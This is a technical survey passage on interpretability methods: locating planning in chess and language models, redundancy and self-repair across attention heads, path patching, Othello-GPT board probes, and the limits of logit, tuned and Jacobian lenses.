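Where to look for a plan in a chess network depends on which moves are planned. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela Chess Zero, a network whose tokens are the squares of the board. The score it outputs for a move depends only on the states at two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it moves to. The researchers suspected that the network also stores future moves at the squares those moves involve.

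"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" tests whether a chess network plans ahead, using puzzles where a good first move prepares for a particular later one. Activations at the target square of the move two turns ahead were unusually important for the network's choice of its current move. Some attention heads seem to help the network consider the consequences of future moves, including one that carries information from the squares of later moves back to those of earlier ones. A simple probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

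The relevant square is the one the later move lands on, so it changes from puzzle to puzzle. If the later move is a rook to e8, the square is e8. A researcher who always patched the same square, or always patched the target of the current move, would miss the future move in most puzzles. Averaging the effect over all 64 squares would dilute it. Jenner and colleagues could look up the square because they knew the best continuation in each puzzle, but someone who doesn't know what a network is planning has to search the whole board.

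A follow-up, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), reports look-ahead to the fifth and seventh moves, counting both players' moves and starting with the current one. Patching the target square of the fifth move affected the choice of the current move in most sets of five-move puzzles. Probe accuracy fell with distance and was low for the seventh move, though still better than on a network with random weights. The importance of future squares also varied strongly between sets of puzzles, so a null result from one set might not hold for another.

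The starting squares of future moves are a poor place to look for the network's look-ahead. They seem to have no significant direct role in it, although they determine those moves just as much as the target squares do.

### Two attempts to search more widely

Two studies from 2025 tried to detect planning without choosing a token in advance. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) applied sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to the output of every MLP in Gemma-2-2B. An SAE expresses an activation as a sum of a few directions, called latents, from a large learned set. Like the features of a transcoder, each latent should ideally stand for one concept.

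They count a latent as planning if it meets two conditions:

1. Applying the model's output step to the latent's direction, as the logit lens does with a state, ranks a word that the model will write later among the top tokens.
2. Subtracting a multiple of this direction from the residual stream changes the next token, changes at least one token between it and the later word, and removes the later word from the output.

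The model has 26 layers with about 16,000 latents each, so a text of 100 tokens has roughly 42 million combinations of layer, latent and token. To reduce this number, Nainani and colleagues first selected 20,000 to 30,000 combinations that together recovered at least 60% of the model's prediction of the next token. They tested these for the first condition, grouped the ones that met it by the word they pointed to, and tested whole groups for the second condition.

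For the carrot couplet, Gemma-2-2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No group of latents met both conditions at any point in the line. Latents that favoured "habit" had an effect only when the model was about to write that word. Nainani and colleagues take this as evidence that the model improvised the rhyme, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku planned its rhyme in advance.

The search could have missed a plan in several ways. SAEs on MLP outputs do not capture what attention heads write to the residual stream, and in Gemma-3-27B, attention outputs rather than MLP outputs carried the rhyme to the newline. The first condition also tests for a particular word. Nainani and colleagues found latents that respond to sounds such as "/et/", and such a latent might prepare a rhyme without ranking "habit" near the top. The second condition requires a plan to affect the next token, so the method does not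 count a plan at steps where the next word would be the same without it.

The negative result may still be right, because Gemma-2-2B is small and the evidence for backward planning in small Qwen3 models is weak. But the result covers only MLP latents that point to whole words, so it doesn't establish that the model does not plan its rhymes.

The same method did find plans in code. Nainani and colleagues ran it on 60 short Python problems that the model had solved. It classified 13 solutions as planned and 11 as improvised, and left the other 36 unclassified. One task was to sort a list of pairs by the second item in each pair. Before the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule, it already had latents active for the "1" that the rule would use to select the second item. When the researchers suppressed these latents, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma,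 and the program failed its test. So the method can detect planning in this model, at least when the plan involves a particular token. A plan involving a sound would have been a better check on the rhyming result.

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, went further and used the states of all prompt tokens at all layers except the last. They trained small transformers on tasks that require different amounts of foresight. In one task, the model continued sequences from an artificial grammar with mostly local rules. In another, it received a graph's connections in random order and had to write a path from a fixed start to a fixed goal.

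They trained one autoencoder to compress all of a prompt's states into one of 256 codes, and another to compress the last-layer state at a later token into one of 64. They then estimated the mutual information between the two codes from how often each pair occurred together. Here, mutual information measures how much the prompt's code reveals about what the model computes later.

The mutual information fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens on the grammar task, but stayed comparatively high on the path-finding task. For short paths, which have two intermediate points, the prompt's code contained more information about the second point than about the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal.

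Each graph had two correct paths and at least one decoy, a path of the same length that never reached the goal. In models trained on ordinary next-token prediction, the prompt's code carried 7.6 times as much information about the unchosen correct path as about a decoy when the paths were short, but only 1.45 times as much when they were long. This suggests that the models retain some information about correct alternatives.

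These results are weaker evidence of planning than successful patches are. The graph determines which paths are correct, so a code that only summarises the graph could contain information about later points before the model has worked out any path. The codes are also coarse, since for short paths each one stands for about 590,000 numbers. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues therefore compare values within one experiment and do not treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning.

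Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also tried probes on the grammar task, in a larger model with 0.3 billion parameters. Each probe was a two-layer network that received the states of all prompt tokens at all layers, about 390,000 numbers for an average prompt. These probes clearly beat random guessing only for the next token. Other probes, trained to predict last-layer states at later tokens, had similar errors however far ahead they predicted. The researchers call the results inconclusive and attribute this to the large number of inputs and outputs.

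The result from probes that read every site at once is therefore ambiguous. The probes may have failed to learn from so large an input, or there may have been little to find, because mutual information also fell quickly on this task. Running the same probes on the path-finding task, where mutual information stayed high, would have helped distinguish these explanations.

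## Information spread over several attention heads

In Gemma-3-27B, attention heads copy the rhyme from the end of a couplet's first line to the newline. To find these heads, Ma and Rui took one head at a time and replaced its output at the newline with its output for a first line with a different rhyme. None of the heads in layers 27 to 45 had a measurable effect by itself. Yet replacing the newline's whole state at the best layer changed the rhyme in 63% of samples.

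Information can be spread over several attention heads because the heads' outputs add up in the residual stream, and later layers receive only the sum. Each head may therefore contribute an amount too small to detect, or several heads may each write the full information, so the model can do without any one of them.

### A signal split over five heads

Suppose a couplet has either rhyme A or rhyme B, and five heads each write one number along the same direction. The number is +0.2 for A and −0.2 for B, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A probe on one head that predicts A when the number is positive is right with probability Φ(0.2) = 57.9%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. On 100 test couplets, random guessing scores between about 40 and 60% in 95% of cases, so a researcher could easily dismiss all five heads.

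The signal grows to 1 in the sum of the five numbers. If the noise is independent from head to head, its standard deviation grows only to √5 ≈ 2.24, and a probe on the sum is right with probability Φ(1/2.24) = 67.3%. If the noise has correlation ρ between each pair of heads, the variance of the sum is 5 + 20ρ, so a positive ρ lowers the probe's accuracy and a negative ρ raises it.

| Noise in the five heads | Probe on one head | Probe on the sum |
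|---|---|---|
| Largely shared (ρ = 0.5) | 57.9% | 60.2% |
| Independent (ρ = 0) | 57.9% | 67.3% |
| Partly cancelling (ρ = −0.2) | 57.9% | 84.1% |

Testing the heads separately gives no hint of which row applies.

Patching one head can fail for a related reason. In a simplified example without noise, each of five heads contributes +1 for rhyme A or −1 for rhyme B, and the model produces A if the total is positive. For a couplet with rhyme A, the total is 5. Switching one head to rhyme B lowers it to 3 and switching two lowers it to 1, so the model still produces A. Switching a third lowers the total to −1 and changes the rhyme. A researcher who counts rhymes, as Ma and Rui did, would see no effect from patching one or two heads, although each carries a fifth of the signal. Measuring the probability of each rhyme would be more sensitive.

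### Parts and copies

If each of the five heads writes a full copy instead, and later layers can use any of them, a patch on one head again shows nothing. Other tests distinguish the two cases:

| Test | Signal split over five heads | Full copy in each of five heads |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on one head's output | near chance | finds the information |
| Remove one head | little or no change | no change |
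| Remove four heads and keep one | behaviour mostly lost | no change |
| Remove all five heads | behaviour lost | behaviour lost |

The direction of a patch matters too. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes a circuit in which either of two components is enough to produce the answer. Damaging one of them in an intact run has no effect, because the other still works. Restoring either one in a damaged run brings the answer back, so restoration reveals both. If the circuit needs both components, only damage reveals them both. Causal tracing, the method used on single facts, works by restoration.

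*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) adds a third arrangement, in which the contributions of two components add up, and proves that both directions of patching find it. But the definition of this arrangement requires each component to contribute significantly, so the proof doesn't cover a signal split into parts too small for a test to detect.

### Five heads in Gemma-3-27B

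Trying every combination of heads is impractical, since even 100 heads form 75 million groups of five. Ma and Rui therefore ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 by their attention weight from the newline to the rhyme word. Three heads attended almost exclusively to that word, with weights of 0.95 to 0.99, and a second group had moderate weights of 0.35 to 0.55. Ma and Rui then replaced the outputs of the highest-ranked heads at the same time.

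| What they replaced at the newline | Second lines with the other rhyme |
|---|---|
| Any one head | no measurable effect |
| The top one, two or three heads | close to 0% |
| The top five heads | 46% |
| The top five heads, with path patching | 57% |
| The whole residual stream at the best layer | 63% |

The three heads that attend almost exclusively to the rhyme word were not enough to show the effect, even together, so a researcher who tested only those three would have missed it.

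The ranking could also have left out relevant heads. An attention weight shows where a head reads, but not what it writes or whether later layers use it. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) describes two first-layer heads in a transformer for tabular data that had equally concentrated attention, but only one had a large effect when removed. So the five heads Ma and Rui selected with this ranking are sufficient, but a different search might find a smaller or better group.

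These results do not establish whether each of the five heads holds part of the rhyme or a full copy. When the researchers replaced one head, the other four still carried the original rhyme, which could have outweighed even a full copy of the new one. Removing four heads and keeping one would test this better.

### Path patching

An ordinary patch changes everything that depends on the patched activation, so it doesn't show which route the information takes. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to test one route at a time. To find out whether head h directly affects some later component R, such as another head or the final output, the researcher proceeds as follows:

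1. The model reads an original prompt and an altered one, and the researcher records the outputs of all heads.
2. The model reads the original prompt again with h's output from the altered prompt. The researcher holds all other heads at their original outputs, so the change can't travel through them, and records the input that R receives.
3. The model reads the original prompt once more, with only R's input replaced by the recorded one. Everything after R runs as usual, and the researcher measures the output.

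*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) later developed the idea into a general method for stating and testing claims about where a behaviour arises.

Ma and Rui used a two-stage version to isolate the route from the rhyme word through the chosen heads to the newline. In the first stage, they ran the model on the original prompt, replaced only the state at the rhyme word, and recorded the chosen heads' outputs at the newline. In the second, they ran the model on the same prompt and inserted the recorded outputs. The rhyme word kept its original state, so the new rhyme could reach the second line only through those outputs.

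Five heads gave 57%, which is 90% of the effect of replacing the whole residual stream. With only five pairs of prompts, the uncertainty is large, and the interval for this share extends above 100%. The difference between 46% and 57% may also be partly due to chance. Randomly chosen groups of heads, whatever their size, had no effect.

Adding more heads did not help. With path patching, the rate fell to 47% for ten heads and 32% for fifteen. Testing a large group of heads at once is therefore not a safe substitute for finding the right ones.

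### Two copies in one state

Copies can mislead even a researcher who works with the whole residual stream, because two heads can write the same information in different directions of the same state. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (Tucker, Eisape and colleagues, 2022) gives a constructed example in which a model's state consists of two identical copies of a sentence's syntactic structure. A probe that has learned to use only the second copy is perfectly accurate, but that copy has no influence on the output because the model's later layers use only the first.

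Suppose the state is (1, 1), where both coordinates hold the same fact, +1 for plural and −1 for singular. The model reads the first coordinate, but the probe has weights (0, 1), so it reads the second.

To test whether the model uses the fact, a researcher edits the state until the probe outputs −1. The usual method is gradient descent, which changes each coordinate in proportion to its influence on the probe. The first coordinate doesn't affect the probe, so the state becomes (1, −1). The probe now indicates singular, but the model still reads plural and its output stays the same. The researcher would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the fact.

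Tucker and colleagues address this with dropout, which sets randomly chosen probe inputs to zero in each round of training. A probe that relies on one copy fails whenever dropout removes that copy. In the example, if the probe has weights w₁ and w₂ and minimises squared error, dropout adds an error proportional to w₁² + w₂². The weights (0, 1) and (½, ½) are equally accurate without dropout, but the added error is half as large for (½, ½), so training favours a probe that uses both copies. When the researcher turns dropout off and edits the state along this probe's gradient, both coordinates change to −1 and the model's output changes.

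To check that real models store syntax redundantly, Tucker and colleagues split BERT's 768-number word vectors into halves and estimated how much information each half contains about a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. In the original BERT, the halves contained 2.2 and 2.6 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and the whole vector contained 2.7, so the halves hold mostly the same information about depth.

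They then trained probes on each layer and edited the states of ambiguous sentences, such as "The man saw the girl and the dog [blank] tall", where the blank could be "was" or "were" depending on how the reader groups the words. Editing the original BERT's states with an ordinary depth probe had little or no effect on the choice of verb. With dropout on 40% of the inputs, the same kind of probe had a much larger effect in the expected direction.

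Dropout also helped change the conclusion about a version of BERT trained to answer questions. An earlier study had found no evidence that this model uses syntax, but Tucker and colleagues found evidence on all three of their sets of ambiguous questions, with larger effects when they used dropout. Editing the states towards the correct grammatical reading improved the model's answers. Longer training also contributed to the different result, because it increased the effect of ordinary probes for the distance between words.

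The dropout probes recovered syntax less well than ordinary probes by the usual measures, so selecting the most accurate probe would have favored one that was less able to reveal what the model uses.

In two other versions of BERT, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, no edit shifted the predicted probabilities by more than 1%. Tucker and colleagues suggest that these models may not use syntax in this way. But the models gave the same answer to every prompt in this test, so an effect would have been hard to detect. One of them scored 99% on another set of grammatical examples, and editing its states there made no significant difference either.

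### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues found another form of redundancy in GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads. They studied prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model completes with "Mary". Using path patching, they identified three heads, which they called name movers, that copy the correct name to the last token. When they replaced the outputs of all three at once with averages over prompts with unrelated names, the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" fell by only 5%.

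After Wang and colleagues removed the name movers, other heads took over their role. They selected the eight with the largest direct effect and called them backup name movers. Four of these closely resembled the original name movers, while the others had behaved differently before the removal. Removing the name movers without examining the other heads would have suggested that the name movers hardly matter.

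Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout during training had taught the model to cope with missing parts. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) ruled this out as a general explanation by finding compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. The researchers asked the model to recall facts and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. In some cases, a later attention layer compensated by contributing more to the answer. Late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the most likely word, also lowered it less.

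When the researchers intervened in the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the loss in the word's score. Researchers call this compensation self-repair.

### How large self-repair is

Later studies confirm that self-repair is common, but find that its size varies and that much of it doesn't come from backup heads. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual heads from several models running on ordinary text. They compared the change in the correct word's score with the head's direct contribution to that score. If a head directly contributes 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2 without it, later parts of the model have repaired 0.3.

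Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from word to word. Removing a head sometimes improved the model's performance. Rushing and Nanda conclude that self-repair is less of a problem for finding a circuit's most important heads, because those stand out even if a test underestimates them. Self-repair can still hide moderately important heads.

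Part of the repair comes from the model rescaling the residual stream to a standard size before it predicts a word. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the model scales up everything that remains, including other contributions to the correct word. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this compensates for about 30% of a head's direct contribution, though they consider the figure rough.

Another part of self-repair comes from components that work against the removed head. If a head adds 1 to a word's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, together they add 0.3. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the score falls by 0.3 instead of 1. The test then understates what the head contributes, even though no backup has taken over. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in the task with Mary and John to two heads that normally work against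 the name movers.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such opposition explains self-repair more generally. Instead of removing a signal, they varied its strength λ from 1 (intact) through 0 (removed) to −1 (reversed). They did this to one or two neurons that largely determine whether a model calls a statement true or false. They then measured how much later components, mostly single neurons, contributed to the verdict. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, these contributions approximately followed a straight line,

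E(λ) = own + γλ,

where "own" is the part that does not depend on the signal and γ measures how strongly the component responds to it. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these opposed the signal. A component that starts working only after a removal would show a bend rather than a line.

In their experiments, rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation examined. This is compatible with the 30% from Rushing and Nanda, because removing a head shrinks the residual stream, while reversing a signal may not. The evidence comes mainly from one task read at one token, so it doesn't rule out true backups elsewhere. In the task with Mary and John, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the line, and all seven opposed the signal.

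Backup heads are hard to find by searching an intact model one head at a time. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a fully dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant head in every single-head test. In GPT-2 small, removing the three name movers lowered the preference for the correct name from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

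The method measures each head's effect before and after removing the name movers, and ranks the heads by how much the effect grows. This ranking placed a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ranking heads by the effect of removing them one at a time from the intact model, and 50% for guessing.

The method requires researchers to already know the main heads. When Gong and colleagues started from other groups of three heads, chosen to do similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%. In a wider test, they removed four kinds of heads, including name movers. The growth in another head's effect correlated only weakly with how much repair that head performed (average rank correlation 0.12).

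## The Othello board and other cases of the right location but the wrong directions

A reader can take its input from the right layer and token and still miss information, because it responds to only some directions of an activation. The best-known case is a small transformer that learned the board game Othello. In 2022, linear probes failed to recover the board from its activations. A year later, researchers changed only the labels that the probes had to predict, and linear probes on the same model recovered the board almost perfectly.

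### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each new disc flips all opposing discs that lie in a straight line between it and another disc of the same colour, so a disc can change colour several times in a game.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only lists of moves, with one token per move, without the rules or a board. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. When the researchers excluded one of the four possible opening moves from the training games, the error rate was still only 0.02%, so the model can't simply have memorised games.

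Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the model's state at the latest move. Linear probes got at least 20.4% of squares wrong at every layer. On an untrained network, the best linear probe got 26.7% wrong, so training seemed to have added little. But a nonlinear probe, a small network with one hidden layer, got 1.7% wrong at its best layer. They concluded that the model's representation of the board "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

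Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same model with different labels. They called a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. The table gives the percentage of squares that each probe got wrong.

| Probe and labels | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 7 |
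|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: linear, black/white/empty | 21.9 | 20.6 | 21.6 | 22.2 |
| Li and colleagues: nonlinear, black/white/empty | 11.3 | 3.4 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Nanda and colleagues: linear, black/white/empty | 25.2 | 25.0 | 25.2 | 25.6 |
| Nanda and colleagues: nonlinear, black/white/empty | 11.4 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Nanda and colleagues: linear, mine/yours/empty | 5.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

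With the new labels, the linear probe did better than the nonlinear probe had done with the old ones.

### Why the labels matter

For an occupied square, let c be +1 for black and −1 for white, and let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". Let p be +1 on odd moves, when "mine" means black, and −1 on even moves, when it means white. Then c = p × m.

Suppose the state contains m along one direction and p along another. A linear probe for colour computes am + bp + k and classifies the disc as black if the result is positive. A disc is black when m and p are equal, so a correct probe must have a + b + k > 0 and −a − b + k > 0. Adding these gives k > 0. A disc is white when m and p differ, so the probe must also have a − b + k < 0 and −a + b + k < 0, which together give k < 0. No linear probe can meet all four conditions, even though m and p are perfectly readable.

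One hidden layer is enough to solve the problem, because |m + p| − 1 equals c in all four cases and two simple units can compute the absolute value. The nonlinear probe could therefore have computed the colour from two facts that the model stores linearly.

This also explains the linear probes' error rates. In Li and colleagues' data, about 47% of squares are occupied. A probe that recognised every occupied square but guessed its colour would get half of these wrong, or 23.5% of all squares, which is close to the 20 to 26% in the table. Linear probes can easily recognise occupied squares, and Nanda and colleagues' probe did so with 98.9% accuracy after only the first layer's attention heads.

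Li and colleagues' negative result was correct for the labels they used, since a disc's colour has no simple linear form in this model, but it does not extend to the board as a whole. Nanda and colleagues likewise regard their findings as adding to the earlier work rather than contradicting it.

### Editing the board

Both teams tested whether the model uses its representation of the board. Li and colleagues used gradient descent to change the model's state at the latest move until the nonlinear probe decoded a different disc on one square. They repeated this at every layer from the fourth on, because later layers would otherwise bring back information about the original board. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. The edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12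 for positions that can arise in play, and from 2.59 to 0.06 for impossible positions.

Nanda and colleagues added the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the model's internal state at each layer. Errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10 when they flipped a disc and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased one, compared with 0.12 and 0.11 for the gradient method. Editing too few layers did not change the predictions enough, so a test at a single layer could have suggested that the model does not use the board.

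Both methods succeed, so these edits can't show which labels fit the model better. At any one move, the player to move is fixed, so turning a black disc white is the same change as turning "mine" into "yours" or the reverse. Li and colleagues' gradient could have moved the state along the right direction even though their probe used the less suitable labels. Better evidence for "mine" and "yours" is that the linear probe works, and that some attention heads attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's.

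Probe accuracy falls late in the game, and the model often determines the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probe first gets the whole board right. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model may need less of the board by then, or may compute it less reliably. But editing the board still reduced errors from 1.99 to 0.11 in the second half of games, so the drop in probe accuracy doesn't mean that the model has stopped using the board.

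### Directions that change from layer to layer

A direction that carries a feature in one layer may not carry it in another, but the logit lens applies the output step to every layer as if all layers used the same directions.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) document failures of the logit lens in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top word in more than half the layers was often the input token. The lens can also systematically favour some words, even where its output looks sensible. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average word probabilities differed from those of the final layer by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final outputs of two Pythia models, one about 75 times larger than the other, differed by only 0.0068 bits.

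Their tuned lens adds a correction for each layer:

TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(Ah + b).

The vector b approximates what later layers add on average, which the logit lens treats as zero. The matrix A maps the layer's directions to those of the final layer. Training adjusts A and b so that the prediction from h matches the model's final prediction. The tuned lens was less biased than the logit lens and predicted the next word better. In Pythia 12B, a correction trained for one layer usually worked on neighbouring layers with little loss, but the loss was larger where the states had a different structure. Any reader trained on a single layer, such as a natural language autoencoder, may also work less well on other layers.

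A lens that better matches the model's final output can be worse at showing intermediate steps. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the answer on prompts that require an unspoken intermediate concept. If a model has to identify John Lennon before it can answer "Yoko Ono", the cruder logit lens might therefore be better for finding Lennon.

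In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained a single sparse autoencoder on the states from all layers of Pythia models. For a given token, a latent was often active at only one layer, and that layer differed between tokens. They had expected a latent to switch on at some layer and stay on, since information persists in the residual stream.

To measure this, they calculated the variance of the layers at which each latent was active. For a single token, this variance was only about 1% of the same latent's variance across all tokens. The variance across tokens was large, at 54 to 86% of the variance for all latents combined. These results changed little when they first corrected the states with a tuned lens. A researcher who looks for a latent at the layer where it was active on one token may therefore miss it on another.

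These figures probably overstate how quickly information disappears. The autoencoder keeps only the strongest latents for each state (32 in the main experiments), so a latent that falls to 33rd place counts as inactive, although its direction may still be present in the state. In larger models, states in neighbouring layers were more similar and latents were active at more layers.

### A weak feature beside a strong one

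Researchers often simplify activations before reading them, for example with principal component analysis. This method finds the direction in which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. If researchers keep only the first few components, they can discard the feature they are looking for.

Suppose a state has two coordinates. The first reflects the topic of the text and has a standard deviation of 20. The second is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. True and false statements are equally common, and truth is unrelated to topic. The variances are 20² = 400 and 1, so the first principal component is the topic, and it explains 400/401 = 99.75% of the variance.

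A researcher who keeps enough principal components to explain 99% of the variance keeps only the one that encodes the topic. A probe on that component does no better than chance at predicting whether a statement is true, while a probe on the discarded coordinate would always be right. The model's later layers can still read the discarded coordinate, because a large weight makes up for its small size.

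Rescaling both coordinates to the same variance would solve the problem here, but not if the two features lay at 45 degrees to the coordinate axes. Both coordinates would then already have a variance of 200.5, and the first component would still explain 99.75% of the variance.

Variance in real activations can be just as uneven. Belrose and colleagues found that two dimensions account for most of the variation in Pythia 12B's hidden states from layer 4 on, so the first principal components in those layers would mostly describe those two dimensions. Methods that learn to reconstruct activations have a similar weakness, since an autoencoder that didn't represent truth at all would lose only 0.25% of the variance in the example.

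### Codes that use size instead of direction

Linear probes assume that a feature corresponds to a direction. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found small networks that store information differently. These networks are recurrent: they read a sequence one token at a time and store what they have read in a single state vector. Their task was to repeat, in order, up to nine random symbols drawn from a set of 30.

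The smallest networks use the same direction for a symbol wherever it occurs, and they mark its position by how strongly they add that direction to the state. This resembles storing the digits 3, 7 and 2 as the number 3.72. No linear formula gives the second digit, because it runs from 0 to 9 again each time the first digit goes up by one. To read it, one has to identify the 3 and subtract it. Similarly, the network outputs the strongest symbol, receives it back as its next input and removes it from the state, which leaves the next symbol as the strongest.

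Csordás and colleagues tested this by trying to replace one symbol in the state with another. In networks with a 64-number state, edits that assumed a separate set of directions for each position never worked. Edits that assumed directions for pairs of neighbouring symbols worked 1% of the time, while edits based on size worked 87% of the time. The method for finding linear directions worked on equally small networks that don't receive their own outputs back, so its failure here was informative.

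Linear probes failed to predict the whole sequence at once from the 64-number state, and adding hidden layers did not help. A probe designed to remove one symbol after another was about 98% accurate.

Networks with 512 or more numbers in their hidden state stored each position in its own directions, as linear probes assume. Csordás and colleagues point out that the size-based code suits only sequences that a network recalls in a fixed order. They did not test transformers, but they speculate that large language models might use similar codes, because these models have to fit very many features into a limited number of dimensions.

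### What the Jacobian lens covers

The Jacobian lens, already used above to look for bridge entities, corrects the logit lens with a matrix J for each layer. In symbols, with t and t′ running over pairs of tokens in the sample texts:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), for t′ ≥ t.

The average removes effects that depend on one particular text and leaves the general tendency of a state to make the model produce certain words, now or later. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) reports that the strongest effects between pairs of tokens are concentrated at short distances and at certain positions. The paper treats the other pairs as noise and proposes leaving them out.

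*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* finds coherent content in a band from about 38% to 92% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's depth. Above this band, the lens mostly shows the next word. The researchers leave open whether the layers below the band contain nothing for this kind of lens to find or the lens fails to detect what is there.

They tried to answer the question by giving the model blends of two country names. A measure that doesn't use the lens showed that, from about the start of the band, the states settled sharply on one country or the other. This suggests that something changes at that depth, but earlier layers could still hold concepts in another form.

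Within the band, the lens also covers only a small share of each state. It has a direction for every word in the vocabulary, more than the state has dimensions, so some combination of these directions could in principle reproduce any state. But typically only about 25 are active at a time beyond what chance would produce, and they account for at most 10% of the variance. Most of what the state contains therefore doesn't show up in the lens's top words.

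The model does use information outside this share. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage whose lines had a fixed width, it broke its lines at roughly the right column, which requires tracking how many characters a line contains. No numbers appeared among the lens's top words, and swapping the lens's directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked how long the line was, number words appeared among the top words at twenty tokens. The model answered "46", and the same swap changed its answer to "65". A researcher who relied on the lens in the first case would have wrongly concluded that the model wasn't keeping count.

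A null result from the lens is more informative about what the model can report. The researchers derived a vector for each of many concepts from the model's states and split it into a part that the lens covers and a remainder. The covered part made up only 6 to 7% of the variance. They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and used each part to swap one concept for another. Swapping the covered part brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% for the remainder. This is also a real case where most of the effect comes from a part with little variance.

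### The objection that a flexible reader finds anything

If every failed probe can be blamed on reading the wrong directions, a flexible enough probe might seem able to find anything. The theorem of Pimentel and colleagues supports this worry, because the activations contain everything that the input determines. Nanda and colleagues warn that a probe with enough capacity may compute or memorise a property instead of reading it from the model. In Othello, the moves determine the board, so a powerful enough probe could in theory work out the board by replaying the moves.

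One check is to run the same probe on an untrained network. On an untrained copy of Othello-GPT, Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe got at least 25.4% of squares wrong, hardly better than the linear probe's 26.7%. The nonlinear probe could not compute the board from the information about the moves that an untrained network preserves, so its success on the trained model depended on what that model had learned.

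Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced another check. A control task gives the probe random labels, for example a random part of speech for each distinct word. The probe can solve this task only by memorising which label goes with which word. Selectivity is then

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

High selectivity suggests that the probe reads the property from the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that when selectivity is low, one cannot tell whether the probe has relied on irrelevant patterns. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for parts of speech were more selective than probes with hidden layers, at similar accuracy.

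*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on a control task's random labels is due to the probe alone. The labels depend on the word's identity, which the activations also contain, so the activations may contribute to that success. The paper's method, which probes a model with a prompt, scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, this would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests pointed to the opposite.

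The control also has to account for the shortcut available to the probe. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which states from a model's written reasoning would lead to a successful patch. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well from a state's position alone. One control gave all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes tested at the main layers beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 AUC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detected more than position.

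Another approach is to train without outside labels. The tuned lens is trained to match the model's own final predictions, and Belrose and colleagues point out that this doesn't reward the lens for learning anything the model hasn't learned. Interventions provide a separate check, because if a probe computes a property on its own, edits based on it should not change the model's behaviour in the right way.

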